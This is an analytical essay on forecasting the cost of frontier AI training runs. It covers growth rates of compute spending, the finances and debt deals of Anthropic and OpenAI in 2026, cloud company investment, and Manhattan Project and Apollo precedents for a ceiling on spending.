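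The choice of hardware prices has a smaller but noticeable effect. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, which have no retail price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their production cost. That cost leaves out the profit included in the price of Nvidia's chips. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost $30 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. When Cottier and colleagues excluded models trained on TPUs, estimated growth rose from 2.4-fold to about threefold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. That sample had only 22 models, and a forecaster who wants to include Google's spending can't leave out the models trained on TPUs.

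Inflation has little effect on estimates of how fast training costs have grown. Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI's costs are in 2023 dollars, adjusted with the American consumer price index. Without that adjustment, inflation of 3% a year would add only about 0.01 OOM a year to the measured growth. Inflation matters more when a forecast compares dollar amounts from years far apart, such as the cost of a training run in 2040 and the GDP of 2021.

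For the largest training runs of today's kind, annual spending growth of 3x to 3.5x (0.48 to 0.54 OOM) seems a better central estimate than 2.4x. Growth of 2.4x is still plausible for a longer period that includes other kinds of AI.

### Extrapolating to $233 billion

In the 2023 study, Cottier also made two forecasts of when the compute for a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, or about 1% of American GDP in 2021, the share Cotra had set as her ceiling. The forecasts show how much the date depends on the growth rate.

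The first extended the historical trend from Minerva, a 2022 Google language model that was the most expensive system in the data at $3.27 million. Growing from $3.27 million to $233 billion, an increase of 4.85 OOM, takes about ten years at 0.49 OOM a year. Epoch AI gives the date as 2032, with a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036. This calculation applies the growth rate of all systems to the cost of the most expensive one, although the study had measured much slower growth for the largest systems.

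The second forecast was Cottier's best guess after adjusting for bias in the cost estimates and for evidence that growth would slow. He started in 2025 with a training run costing $380 million and used a growth rate of 0.2 OOM a year. This moved the date for reaching the threshold to 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. Cottier warned that the adjustments relied partly on intuition.

The first forecast implies a cost of about $55 million at the start of 2025, and the second started seven times higher. At the old growth rate, this would have brought the date forward to about 2030, but slower growth delayed it by some eight years or more. Uncertainty about the growth rate also explains most of the 29-year interval. The remaining gap of 2.8 OOM takes nine years to close at 0.3 OOM a year and 28 years at 0.1, the two ends of Cottier's range.

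If training costs grew from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025 at the rates found in the later measurements, they would pass $233 billion in mid-2030 at 0.54 OOM a year, in mid-2032 at 0.38, or in late 2038 at 0.2. These dates are not adjusted for inflation and assume that somebody could raise the money.

### Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch AI's table has had no new entry showing the cost of a frontier training run since 2025, but filings and press reports have revealed more about the labs' total compute spending. You found that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

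One of those amounts covers a year and the other a quarter, so the quarterly amount must be annualized before comparing them. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 92 times its spending in 2023. The middle of that quarter is a little over three years after the middle of 2023, which gives about 4.3-fold growth a year. Using the quarterly amount without multiplying it by four would give 2.7-fold.

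The figures in between fit the same trend. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 16 times the 2023 figure, or fourfold growth a year. Growth seems to have been faster in 2026, since Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of the year and more than that in the third quarter alone. However, a few months of rapid growth are weak evidence of a new trend, because spending can jump when chips rented under a large contract come into use. Compute costs equalled 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

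Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cites reports that OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 level. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 would roughly triple the bill again. The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends on which compute spending is counted for 2024. Tripling to $15 billion implies about $5 billion for 2024, close to the $4.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training and inference. If the 2024 total also includes other research compute, the growth factor falls to between 2.2 and 2.5.

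Part of Anthropic's faster growth is probably catching up, much as language models grew fastest before they reached the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. Growth while closing such a gap is weaker evidence of how fast the industry's largest budget will grow. Both companies are also among the most successful labs of the past few years, and a sample of today's leaders leaves out labs that fell behind because they could not keep raising their spending.

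These growth rates are for the total compute bill, including the cost of serving customers. They are similar to the threefold to 3.5-fold growth of the largest training runs, but this could be a coincidence, since OpenAI's research compute appears to have grown more slowly than its total bill between 2024 and 2025.

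## Projecting what companies will be able to pay

An alternative to extrapolating past training costs is to estimate how much AI companies will earn, how much investors and lenders will give them, and how much of the total they would spend on compute. Extrapolation alone doesn't account for who would pay for the next tenfold increase. The choice of method affects the forecast. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar analysed, participants with low forecasts of training costs mostly applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Those with high forecasts started from company budgets or the costs of past mega-projects and assumed that labs' spending would grow quickly towards those levels.

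### The budget identity

A lab's compute spending in any year has to equal the money it finds for it:

compute spending = revenue × share of revenue spent on compute + new equity + new debt + support from a parent company

New equity is money from selling shares, and new debt is money from borrowing. Both count only in the year when the lab spends them on compute. If a lab raises $60 billion and keeps $50 billion in the bank, it adds at most $10 billion to that year's compute budget. Parent companies matter for labs such as Google DeepMind, which can draw on Google's profits, and xAI, which SpaceX owns. The equation is true by definition, so forecasters need to estimate each term before they can use it to predict spending.

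Anthropic, for example, had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, including $6.8 billion for compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. The remaining $2.9 billion went to salaries and other costs. If revenue covered those costs first, $1.6 billion was left for compute (36% of revenue), and investors paid the other $5.2 billion.

When another company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to a lab, the lab's budget should include the lease payments but not the loan. This arrangement lets the lab pay later, but the money for the lease still has to come from customers or investors.

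### Cotra's route to a $100 billion run

Cotra's spending forecast used this kind of reasoning. According to Hadshar, she started from a company that spends $1 billion on compute for one training run in 2025 and has the incentive of building a transformative model. She then estimated how much such a company could afford by 2040:

1. The relevant technology companies held about $50 billion to $100 billion in cash.
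2. Their market values tended to be about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion.
3. They could probably borrow up to half of their market value. Borrowing 10% of $1 trillion would bring in $100 billion, and borrowing 50% would bring in $500 billion.
4. A company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project, especially if progress in AI increased these companies' share of the economy.
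5. Dividing this by her ratio of project cost to final run, 2 to 10, suggested about $100 billion for the run.

Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, but with a doubling time of exactly two years, the run in 2040 would cost $181 billion instead of $100 billion.

Her starting point was about twice the largest cost in Epoch AI's table for 2025, the $500 million for Grok 4, although it also covered runs that a developer never releases. Her estimate of cash now looks low. Anthropic, which did not exist when Cotra wrote her report, filed a Form S-1, the document required before a US stock market listing, in October 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion,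 according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these come to about $200 billion, twice the top of Cotra's range.

The market value of $1 trillion was also too low for today's leaders. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it began trading (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). But nobody has tested whether a lab could borrow half its market value. The nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI has traced to Anthropic's data centres and chips equals about 3% of Anthropic's. Lenders also relied on the equipment, lease payments and supplier guarantees, none of which grows automatically when a share price rises.

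More fundamentally, the five steps don't explain why the year should be 2040. They use cash and market values from 2020, so by this reasoning a large company could already have paid for a $100 billion run that year. Anthropic could pay for one now if the project cost only twice as much as the run, but it would have to use nearly all its money, some of which it owes to suppliers, and no supplier could deliver that many chips at once. The largest known training runs still cost a small fraction of $100 billion.

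Cotra's argument therefore supports her estimate of how much a company could eventually spend better than it supports the two-year doubling time, which depends on how quickly companies become willing to spend what they can afford. Starting from Grok 4's cost in July 2025, the cost of a training run would reach $100 billion in late 2040 if it doubled every two years, and in late 2029 if it grew 3.5-fold a year.

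### Revenue and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two largest independent labs pay for their compute in different ways. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue, excluding items such as stock-based pay.

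| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic's revenue now roughly covers its costs. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. This fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute. Nolan writes that Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

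Anthropic's accounts show a much larger loss, $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Tully explains that almost all of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, not from spending. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic has so far kept most of the money in the budget identity's equity term for later years.

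OpenAI depends on investors to fund its current spending. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion, so its costs were about $21 billion. Its planned compute spending of $50 billion for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which is more than its third-quarter revenue. A funding round in March 2026 raised $122 billion, enough to cover losses at the third-quarter rate for a little under three years. The money would run out much sooner if losses grew with the compute budget.

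Part of the revenue gap between the two companies is due to accounting. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Forecasters should therefore be careful about applying an estimate of the share of revenue one lab spends on compute to the other.

### Loans and long-term contracts

By borrowing, a lab can get far more hardware than it could buy with its own money, as Anthropic has recently done. Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion loan package for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in about 16 stages, buys the equipment as it arrives, leases it to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from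 the sale of TPU systems, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

The interest rates give some idea of how lenders judge the risk. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% a year, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also last to be repaid. Five data centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion, with Google guaranteeing some of the rent.

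Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, since Anthropic's suppliers and lenders arranged much of its financing before its revenue rose sharply in 2026. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028, which would require around $700 billion of loans at the price of the first package. The case is good evidence that tens of billions of dollars are available but weaker evidence about hundreds of billions, because Broadcom and Google can guarantee only so much debt before lenders start to worry about them too. If a customer fails, a supplier that guaranteed its debt both loses sales and has to cover the debt.

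Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has raised. Its amended filing of November 2026 lists commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. It also reports that about $214 billion is under agreements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions. The remaining $680 billion is ten times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

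These contracts help check a growth rate. If Anthropic's compute spending grew smoothly from $40 billion a year at fourfold a year, it would spend about $100 billion over those 12 months, reaching an annual rate of $160 billion only at the end. The payments due cover about two thirds of that $100 billion, enough on their own for about 2.3-fold growth. Anthropic could make up the difference with short-term purchases, on which it already spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic may pay for compute before or after using it.

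The payments due under Anthropic's contracts between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average less than $120 billion a year. Fourfold growth would require several times as much by 2028, so Anthropic would have to sign many more contracts soon to grow that fast.

### Investment by the cloud companies

The companies that rent compute to the labs are spending much more than the labs themselves. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had over $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year have grown since January:

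| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, but it reduced this because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. By the end of October, the companies were beginning to describe their 2027 plans in general terms. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolates past growth to more than $1 trillion in 2027, from $770 billion in 2026. That would be a rise of about 1.3-fold, much slower than the threefold to fourfold growth in the labs' compute spending. The labs can grow faster than their suppliers for a while by renting a larger share of the available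 chips, but only until they rent all of them.

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital expenditure at five of them, including Oracle, would overtake this cash in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund further growth from savings, new shares or borrowing. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

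These figures mean that a rich parent company's support for its lab now depends on whether investors keep lending or buying new shares, as well as on the parent's profits. Independent labs depend on investors in the same way.

### Three more years of fourfold growth

If Anthropic's compute spending of $40 billion a year quadruples every year, it will reach $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two and about $2.6 trillion after three. The next table shows where the money could come from if Anthropic continues to spend 58% of its revenue on compute and investors, lenders or a partner company cover the rest of the compute spending. All amounts are yearly rates.

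| | Compute spending | Revenue needed without outside money | Outside money if revenue triples each year | Outside money if revenue doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | $40 billion | $69 billion | none | none |
| Q3 2027 | $160 billion | $276 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Q3 2028 | $640 billion | $1.1 trillion | $280 billion | $480 billion |
| Q3 2029 | $2.6 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

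The first year looks affordable in every column. Even if its revenue only doubled, Anthropic could cover the gap from its reserves of about $200 billion, as long as its other costs did not also grow faster than revenue.

The second year would be much harder. Within a year, Anthropic would need to raise more than three times as much as in its record share sale if revenue were tripling, and about six times as much if revenue were doubling. To avoid outside money, it would need yearly revenue of $1.1 trillion. Walmart, one of the world's largest companies by revenue, takes in about $700 billion.

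By the third year, outside funding would be two to three times the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Compute spending alone would exceed 2% of world output, which raises the separate issue of a spending ceiling.

Spending a larger share of revenue on compute would not help for long. If Anthropic raised the share from 58% to 85%, it could buy about 1.5 times as much compute with the same revenue, but that covers only a little over three months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. Threefold growth would not delay the problem much either. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026, growing threefold a year, reaches $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029. It passes the amounts in the table's last two rows no more than about six months after Anthropic does.

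The lab's total compute bill is also much larger than the cost of its final training runs. If 60% of the bill goes to research and a tenth of that to final runs, a bill of $640 billion includes about $38 billion for final runs. A single run could keep growing quickly after growth in the total budget slows, if the lab moves compute to it from experiments or serving customers.

### Evidence that revenue could keep up

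People who expect spending to keep growing can point out that revenue has recently grown faster than it would need to according to the table. Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its growth slowed to 47% in that quarter, but even that rate would amount to 4.7-fold growth if it lasted a year. The number of business customers paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year, which is close to the growth of its compute spending.

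Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. The usual limits on company growth have not applied to these two so far, but a forecaster who needs several more years of such growth has almost no earlier cases to rely on.

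Demand for the product also seems to exceed supply. In *The Epoch Brief*, Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process and produce, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold, though they consider the comparison difficult. Growth in token demand also overstates revenue growth if tokens get cheaper. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Still, Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute, so it probably wasn't struggling to find uses for it.

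Whether revenue can reach $1 trillion depends on what the models can do. That sum is nearly 1% of world output in 2023, and customers probably wouldn't pay it for better chatbots and coding tools alone, but they might for systems that can do a large part of office work. This makes the forecast partly circular, because the timeline model uses spending to estimate when AI will become that capable, and spending depends on AI becoming more capable along the way. A forecaster can reduce the problem by making each year's budget depend on the revenue that the previous year's models could plausibly earn.

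### Evidence for a funding contraction

The argument for a contraction rests largely on a mismatch between committed costs and uncertain income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must pay for its cloud contracts while its customers can leave at any time. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the original filing, of which 70% cannot be cancelled. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers about the same amount and would have to cut other costs, raise money at a bad time or renegotiate.

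OpenAI's results give a second reason for doubt. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Its losses are shrinking relative to revenue but still growing in dollars. The revenue shortfall shows that plans shared with investors can be wrong by a large amount within weeks, though it doesn't show that demand is weak.

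Another concern is whether the industry as a whole can raise enough capital, which the technology news site The Information describes as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030. Epoch AI estimates a lower upfront cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. Building 156 gigawatts would cost $5.9 trillion at that price and $7.8 trillion at Huang's. Even the lower total, spread over four years, is about $1.5 trillion a year, roughly twice what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026.

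Investment can contract even when the technology works, as it did after the British railway boom of the 1840s. Investors bought shares in new railway companies, usually paying a small deposit and owing the rest as construction went on. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until about 1847 because the companies had already started building and could demand the remaining payments. By 1850, spending had fallen by more than half. Many investors lost money, though the railways stayed in use.

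The American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s resembles the present financing more closely. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Share prices peaked in 2000, large borrowers such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry's capital expenditure fell by roughly half within about three years, even though internet traffic kept growing. Investment in AI could similarly stop growing while use of AI increases, if investors have paid for capacity expecting use to grow even faster.

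Much of the fibre lay unused when the telecommunications boom ended, while AI companies currently complain of too little compute. The cloud companies also have large profitable businesses outside AI, whereas most of the failed telecommunications companies had no comparable businesses outside telecommunications. But rails and cables last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so labs could rely on equipment from a past boom only briefly. During that time, rental prices would probably fall, and a lab with money left could train a larger model than its reduced budget would have bought at earlier prices.

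In a contraction, the terms of the budget identity would probably fall together. Disappointing revenue would lower share prices, making new equity more expensive, and lenders would ask for higher interest or stronger guarantees just as suppliers became less able to provide those guarantees. In 2022, Cotra responded to a sharp fall in technology shares by judging a $1 billion training run by 2025 somewhat less likely. A model that samples each source of money independently will often pair weak revenue with plentiful borrowing, and so underestimate the probability of a sharp fall in spending.

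Current evidence suggests that the leading labs can afford to triple or quadruple their compute spending each year until about the end of 2027. Reserves and signed contracts already cover much of the increase. After that, spending growth should depend mainly on revenue growth, and a slowdown to about twofold a year seems more likely than a third year of fourfold growth. Forecasts should include a separate path for a possible contraction, because slightly lowering the average growth rate does not represent one well. If spending halved over two years and then doubled every year for three, it would end at 4 times its starting level, compared with 32 times if it had doubled every year for five years, a difference of 0.9 OOM.

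## Setting a ceiling on spending

If spending kept growing exponentially, even at the slow rate Cotra assumed after 2025, it would eventually exceed the world's output. With a training run that cost $1 billion in 2025 and a cost that doubled every two years, this would happen around 2060. A forecast for the next two or three years usually doesn't need a spending ceiling, but Cotra's model does because it runs to 2100.

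Her ceiling for a single training run is 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year, about the American average over the past few decades. According to Hadshar, growth in spending slows as it approaches this level. A simplified version of the rule is

spending on the largest run = the smaller of trend spending and 1% of that year's GDP

If the ceiling rises 3% a year from $233 billion in 2021, while spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, spending reaches the ceiling in late 2042 at roughly $440 billion. From then on, spending grows by only 0.013 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.15, and takes 78 years to grow tenfold.

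The assumed GDP growth rate affects the ceiling much less than the share of GDP at which it is set. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives annualised real growth of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third. Even if growth stayed at 4.3% for 20 years, the ceiling would then be only 1.3 times as high as with 3% growth. Setting the ceiling at 3% of GDP instead of 1% would triple it immediately.

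The ceiling also depends on which economy it is a percentage of. Large technology companies sell worldwide, which is a reason to use world output. World output is about four times American GDP, so a ceiling of 1% would be 0.6 OOM higher. Cotra considered this but expected cooperation to be weaker across the world than within a country, so she would have wanted a lower percentage. National GDP also gave her more precedents to compare with.

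### The Manhattan and Apollo precedents

Cotra based the 1% on two American projects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years (an average of 0.34% a year), and the Apollo moon programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years (an average of 0.9% a year). A 1% ceiling is slightly above Apollo's yearly average and about three times the Manhattan Project's.

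Other figures for the same projects are lower. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress, found that each project cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. Apollo cannot have averaged 0.9% over four years if its peak was 0.4%. Cotra's figure may be higher because it covers all of NASA. Apollo received only $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts all of NASA at around 0.8% of GDP at its peak, which is closer to Cotra's figure but still below it.

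Cotra's percentages also look too high compared with the total costs in Stine's report. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, the whole programme cost about 2.6% of one year's GDP, which is less than Cotra counted for just four years. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about 1% of one year's GDP, when American GDP was a little over $200 billion a year.

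| | Total, Cotra | Yearly average, Cotra | Total, from Stine's costs | Peak year, Stine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7% | 0.34% | about 1% | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | 3.6% (four peak years) | 0.9% | about 2.6% (14 years) | 0.4% |

But the precedents may also understate what a country could pay, because they show what the bomb and the moon landings cost, not the most the government would have spent. An early estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million. The final cost was about 15 times higher, and leaders in Congress kept approving the money while knowing almost nothing about the project. In its peak year, the project took 1% of federal spending, and Stine's figures imply that federal spending was then around 40% of GDP. The wartime government could probably have spent several times more on the bomb if it had believed it needed to.

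### What a run at 1% of GDP would require

The figures for both precedents cover whole projects, while Cotra's ceiling applies only to the final training run. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a run costing 1% of GDP would put the whole project at 2% to 10% of GDP. American GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, so the project would cost roughly $600 billion to $3 trillion.

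The fairest comparison is between total costs, since an AI project could also take several years. At the low end, 2% of a year's GDP is between the totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. At the high end, 10% is about three times Cotra's total for Apollo and ten times the Manhattan total based on Stine's costs. A project as large as either one would leave between 0.1% and 1.8% of GDP for the final run, depending on whose totals and which ratio the forecaster uses. A final run costing 1% of GDP is possible, though in the upper part of this range.

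Buying the hardware would be harder than paying for its use in a single run. A 100-day run uses up about 7% of the value of chips that last four years. For the run to use up $300 billion of hardware, somebody would have to install chips and servers worth about $4.5 trillion, or roughly 15% of American GDP. The owner could use them for other work afterwards, but would have to finance them first. A run twice as long would need half as much hardware for the same cost. But Hadshar reports that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought experiments lasting more than a few months were unwise, and that the amount of hardware developers can use at once might therefore limit the cost of a single run.

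Total investment in AI is already above 1% of GDP. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) calculates that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX now have combined capital expenditure at an annual rate of $1 trillion, about 3% of American GDP, though they spend part of it abroad.

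*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that investment in American AI data centres will total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. This averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took during their American investment booms. The projection depends on the United States completing 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt.

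Training runs are still well below Cotra's ceiling, because very little of this capital expenditure goes into any single run. About a third of the cost of a new AI data centre pays for buildings and power, and many companies share the chips. Suppose one lab used a quarter of the compute that $1 trillion a year pays for, devoted 60% of its share to research, and put a tenth of that research compute into final training runs. Those final runs would cost $15 billion a year, or about 0.05% of GDP. The ceiling is about 600 times the $500 million cost of Grok 4's training run.

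The investment figures show that markets can finance AI on a larger scale than either precedent, without a war or a government programme. This makes a project costing 2% of a year's GDP fairly easy to imagine. The figures give less support to a project costing 10%, because a single developer would need as much money as the six largest spenders invest over several years.

### How large a national project could get

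Berg and Ho estimated what would happen if the US government took charge of AI development, combined private companies' computing resources and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo-era NASA did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% would mean a budget of $122 billion a year, and NASA's 0.8% would mean $244 billion.

They then worked out what the larger budget could buy over three years, assuming that 80% of the money would go to hardware and that computing speed per dollar would rise 30% each year. If all the chips worked on one training run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, using a less precise number format that doubles their speed, the run would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second calculation, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, gave the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and a run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

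In July 2025, Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run then known and around two years ahead of the existing trend. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies had recently planned to install in 2027.

The estimate is more useful as a check on supply than as evidence of willingness to spend, because Berg and Ho based the budget on historical precedent and assumed ample political support. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, that a government buying so many would push up prices, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before attempting training runs a thousand times larger.

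A developer spending at Apollo's rate of $244 billion a year for three years could buy $586 billion of hardware. A 100-day run would use up about $40 billion of that hardware's value, or 0.13% of GDP. Cotra's ceiling allows a run seven or eight times as expensive.

Private investment has since exceeded the project's budget. If the government had the $1 trillion a year that the six companies now invest, the same calculation would give a run costing about $160 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. To spend 1% of GDP on a 100-day run, a national project would need about twice the six companies' current combined investment for three years, and would have to stop using the chips for customers during the run.

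### Estimating the ceiling from expected returns

Another approach is to ask how much investment in AI would be worthwhile. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) does this for the whole world with an economic model. In the model, investment buys computing hardware and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of paid tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

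The model in the technical paper *GATE* (2025) has a single imaginary planner, rather than separate companies and governments, who divides world output between consumption, AI and other investment to maximise the present value of consumption. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic, but reports that the best level of investment may exceed 10% of world GDP under a range of assumptions, about 50 times the level of early 2025.

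In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests $25 trillion in 2025 alone, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho attribute this mainly to the value of human work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all of that work, getting it even one year earlier would justify enormous spending now, long before AI produces much.

One objection is that actual investment is far lower. By Van Nieuwerburgh's count, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent a little over $400 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, a sixtieth of the amount in GATE. Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the difference. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, but allowing for this barely changed the result. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered the optimal investment to 15% of world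 output, still far above the actual level. Among other explanations, they suggest that investors may fear future regulation and taxes or dislike risks they cannot estimate, and that the model may contain mistakes.

Potlogea and Ho see the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but a forecaster needs to know what developers will spend. Unlike a developer, the planner in GATE can redirect a quarter of the world's income without persuading lenders, and it has no competitors. GATE also covers chip factories, research and the hardware for running AI, so its percentages cannot replace Cotra's 1%, which is for one training run. GATE does suggest that a lack of potential profit is unlikely to set the ceiling if investors believe that AI can eventually do most work.

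Cotra herself suggested a calculation for a single company, though her model does not use one. It would start with the value that a transformative model would create and estimate how much of it the developer could keep:

most the project is worth = value created per year × share the developer keeps × years before rivals catch up × chance of success

Suppose the model adds 10% to world output, or about $12 trillion a year. If the developer keeps 5% of this for three years and has a one-in-four chance of success, the project is worth about $450 billion before discounting for the delay in earning it. Dividing by Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 leaves $45 billion to $225 billion for the final run, or about 0.15% to 0.7% of American GDP.

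These inputs are illustrative, and errors in them multiply. Tripling both the share the developer keeps and the years before rivals catch up would make the project worth nine times as much. Transformative AI as Cotra defines it would also create far more value than this. She expected companies to spend less than such a calculation would justify, because they might be unable to raise the money. Epoch AI similarly says in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that continued fast scaling depends on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The firm-level calculation is still easier to use than GATE, because it concerns a single buyer and a forecaster can compare the result with what lenders and shareholders have provided.

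### Whether AI could raise its own ceiling

A ceiling defined as a share of GDP rises with GDP, so AI that speeds up economic growth would also raise the amount that developers can spend. Some forecasters in the tournament expected this effect to be very large. According to Hadshar, one forecast astronomical spending on the largest project because AI might cause an economic explosion.

The usual reply is that the growth would come too late, because the developer has to pay for the first transformative model before that model can transform the economy. Growth of 30% a year would raise the ceiling tenfold in about nine years, but the event being forecast would already have happened by then.

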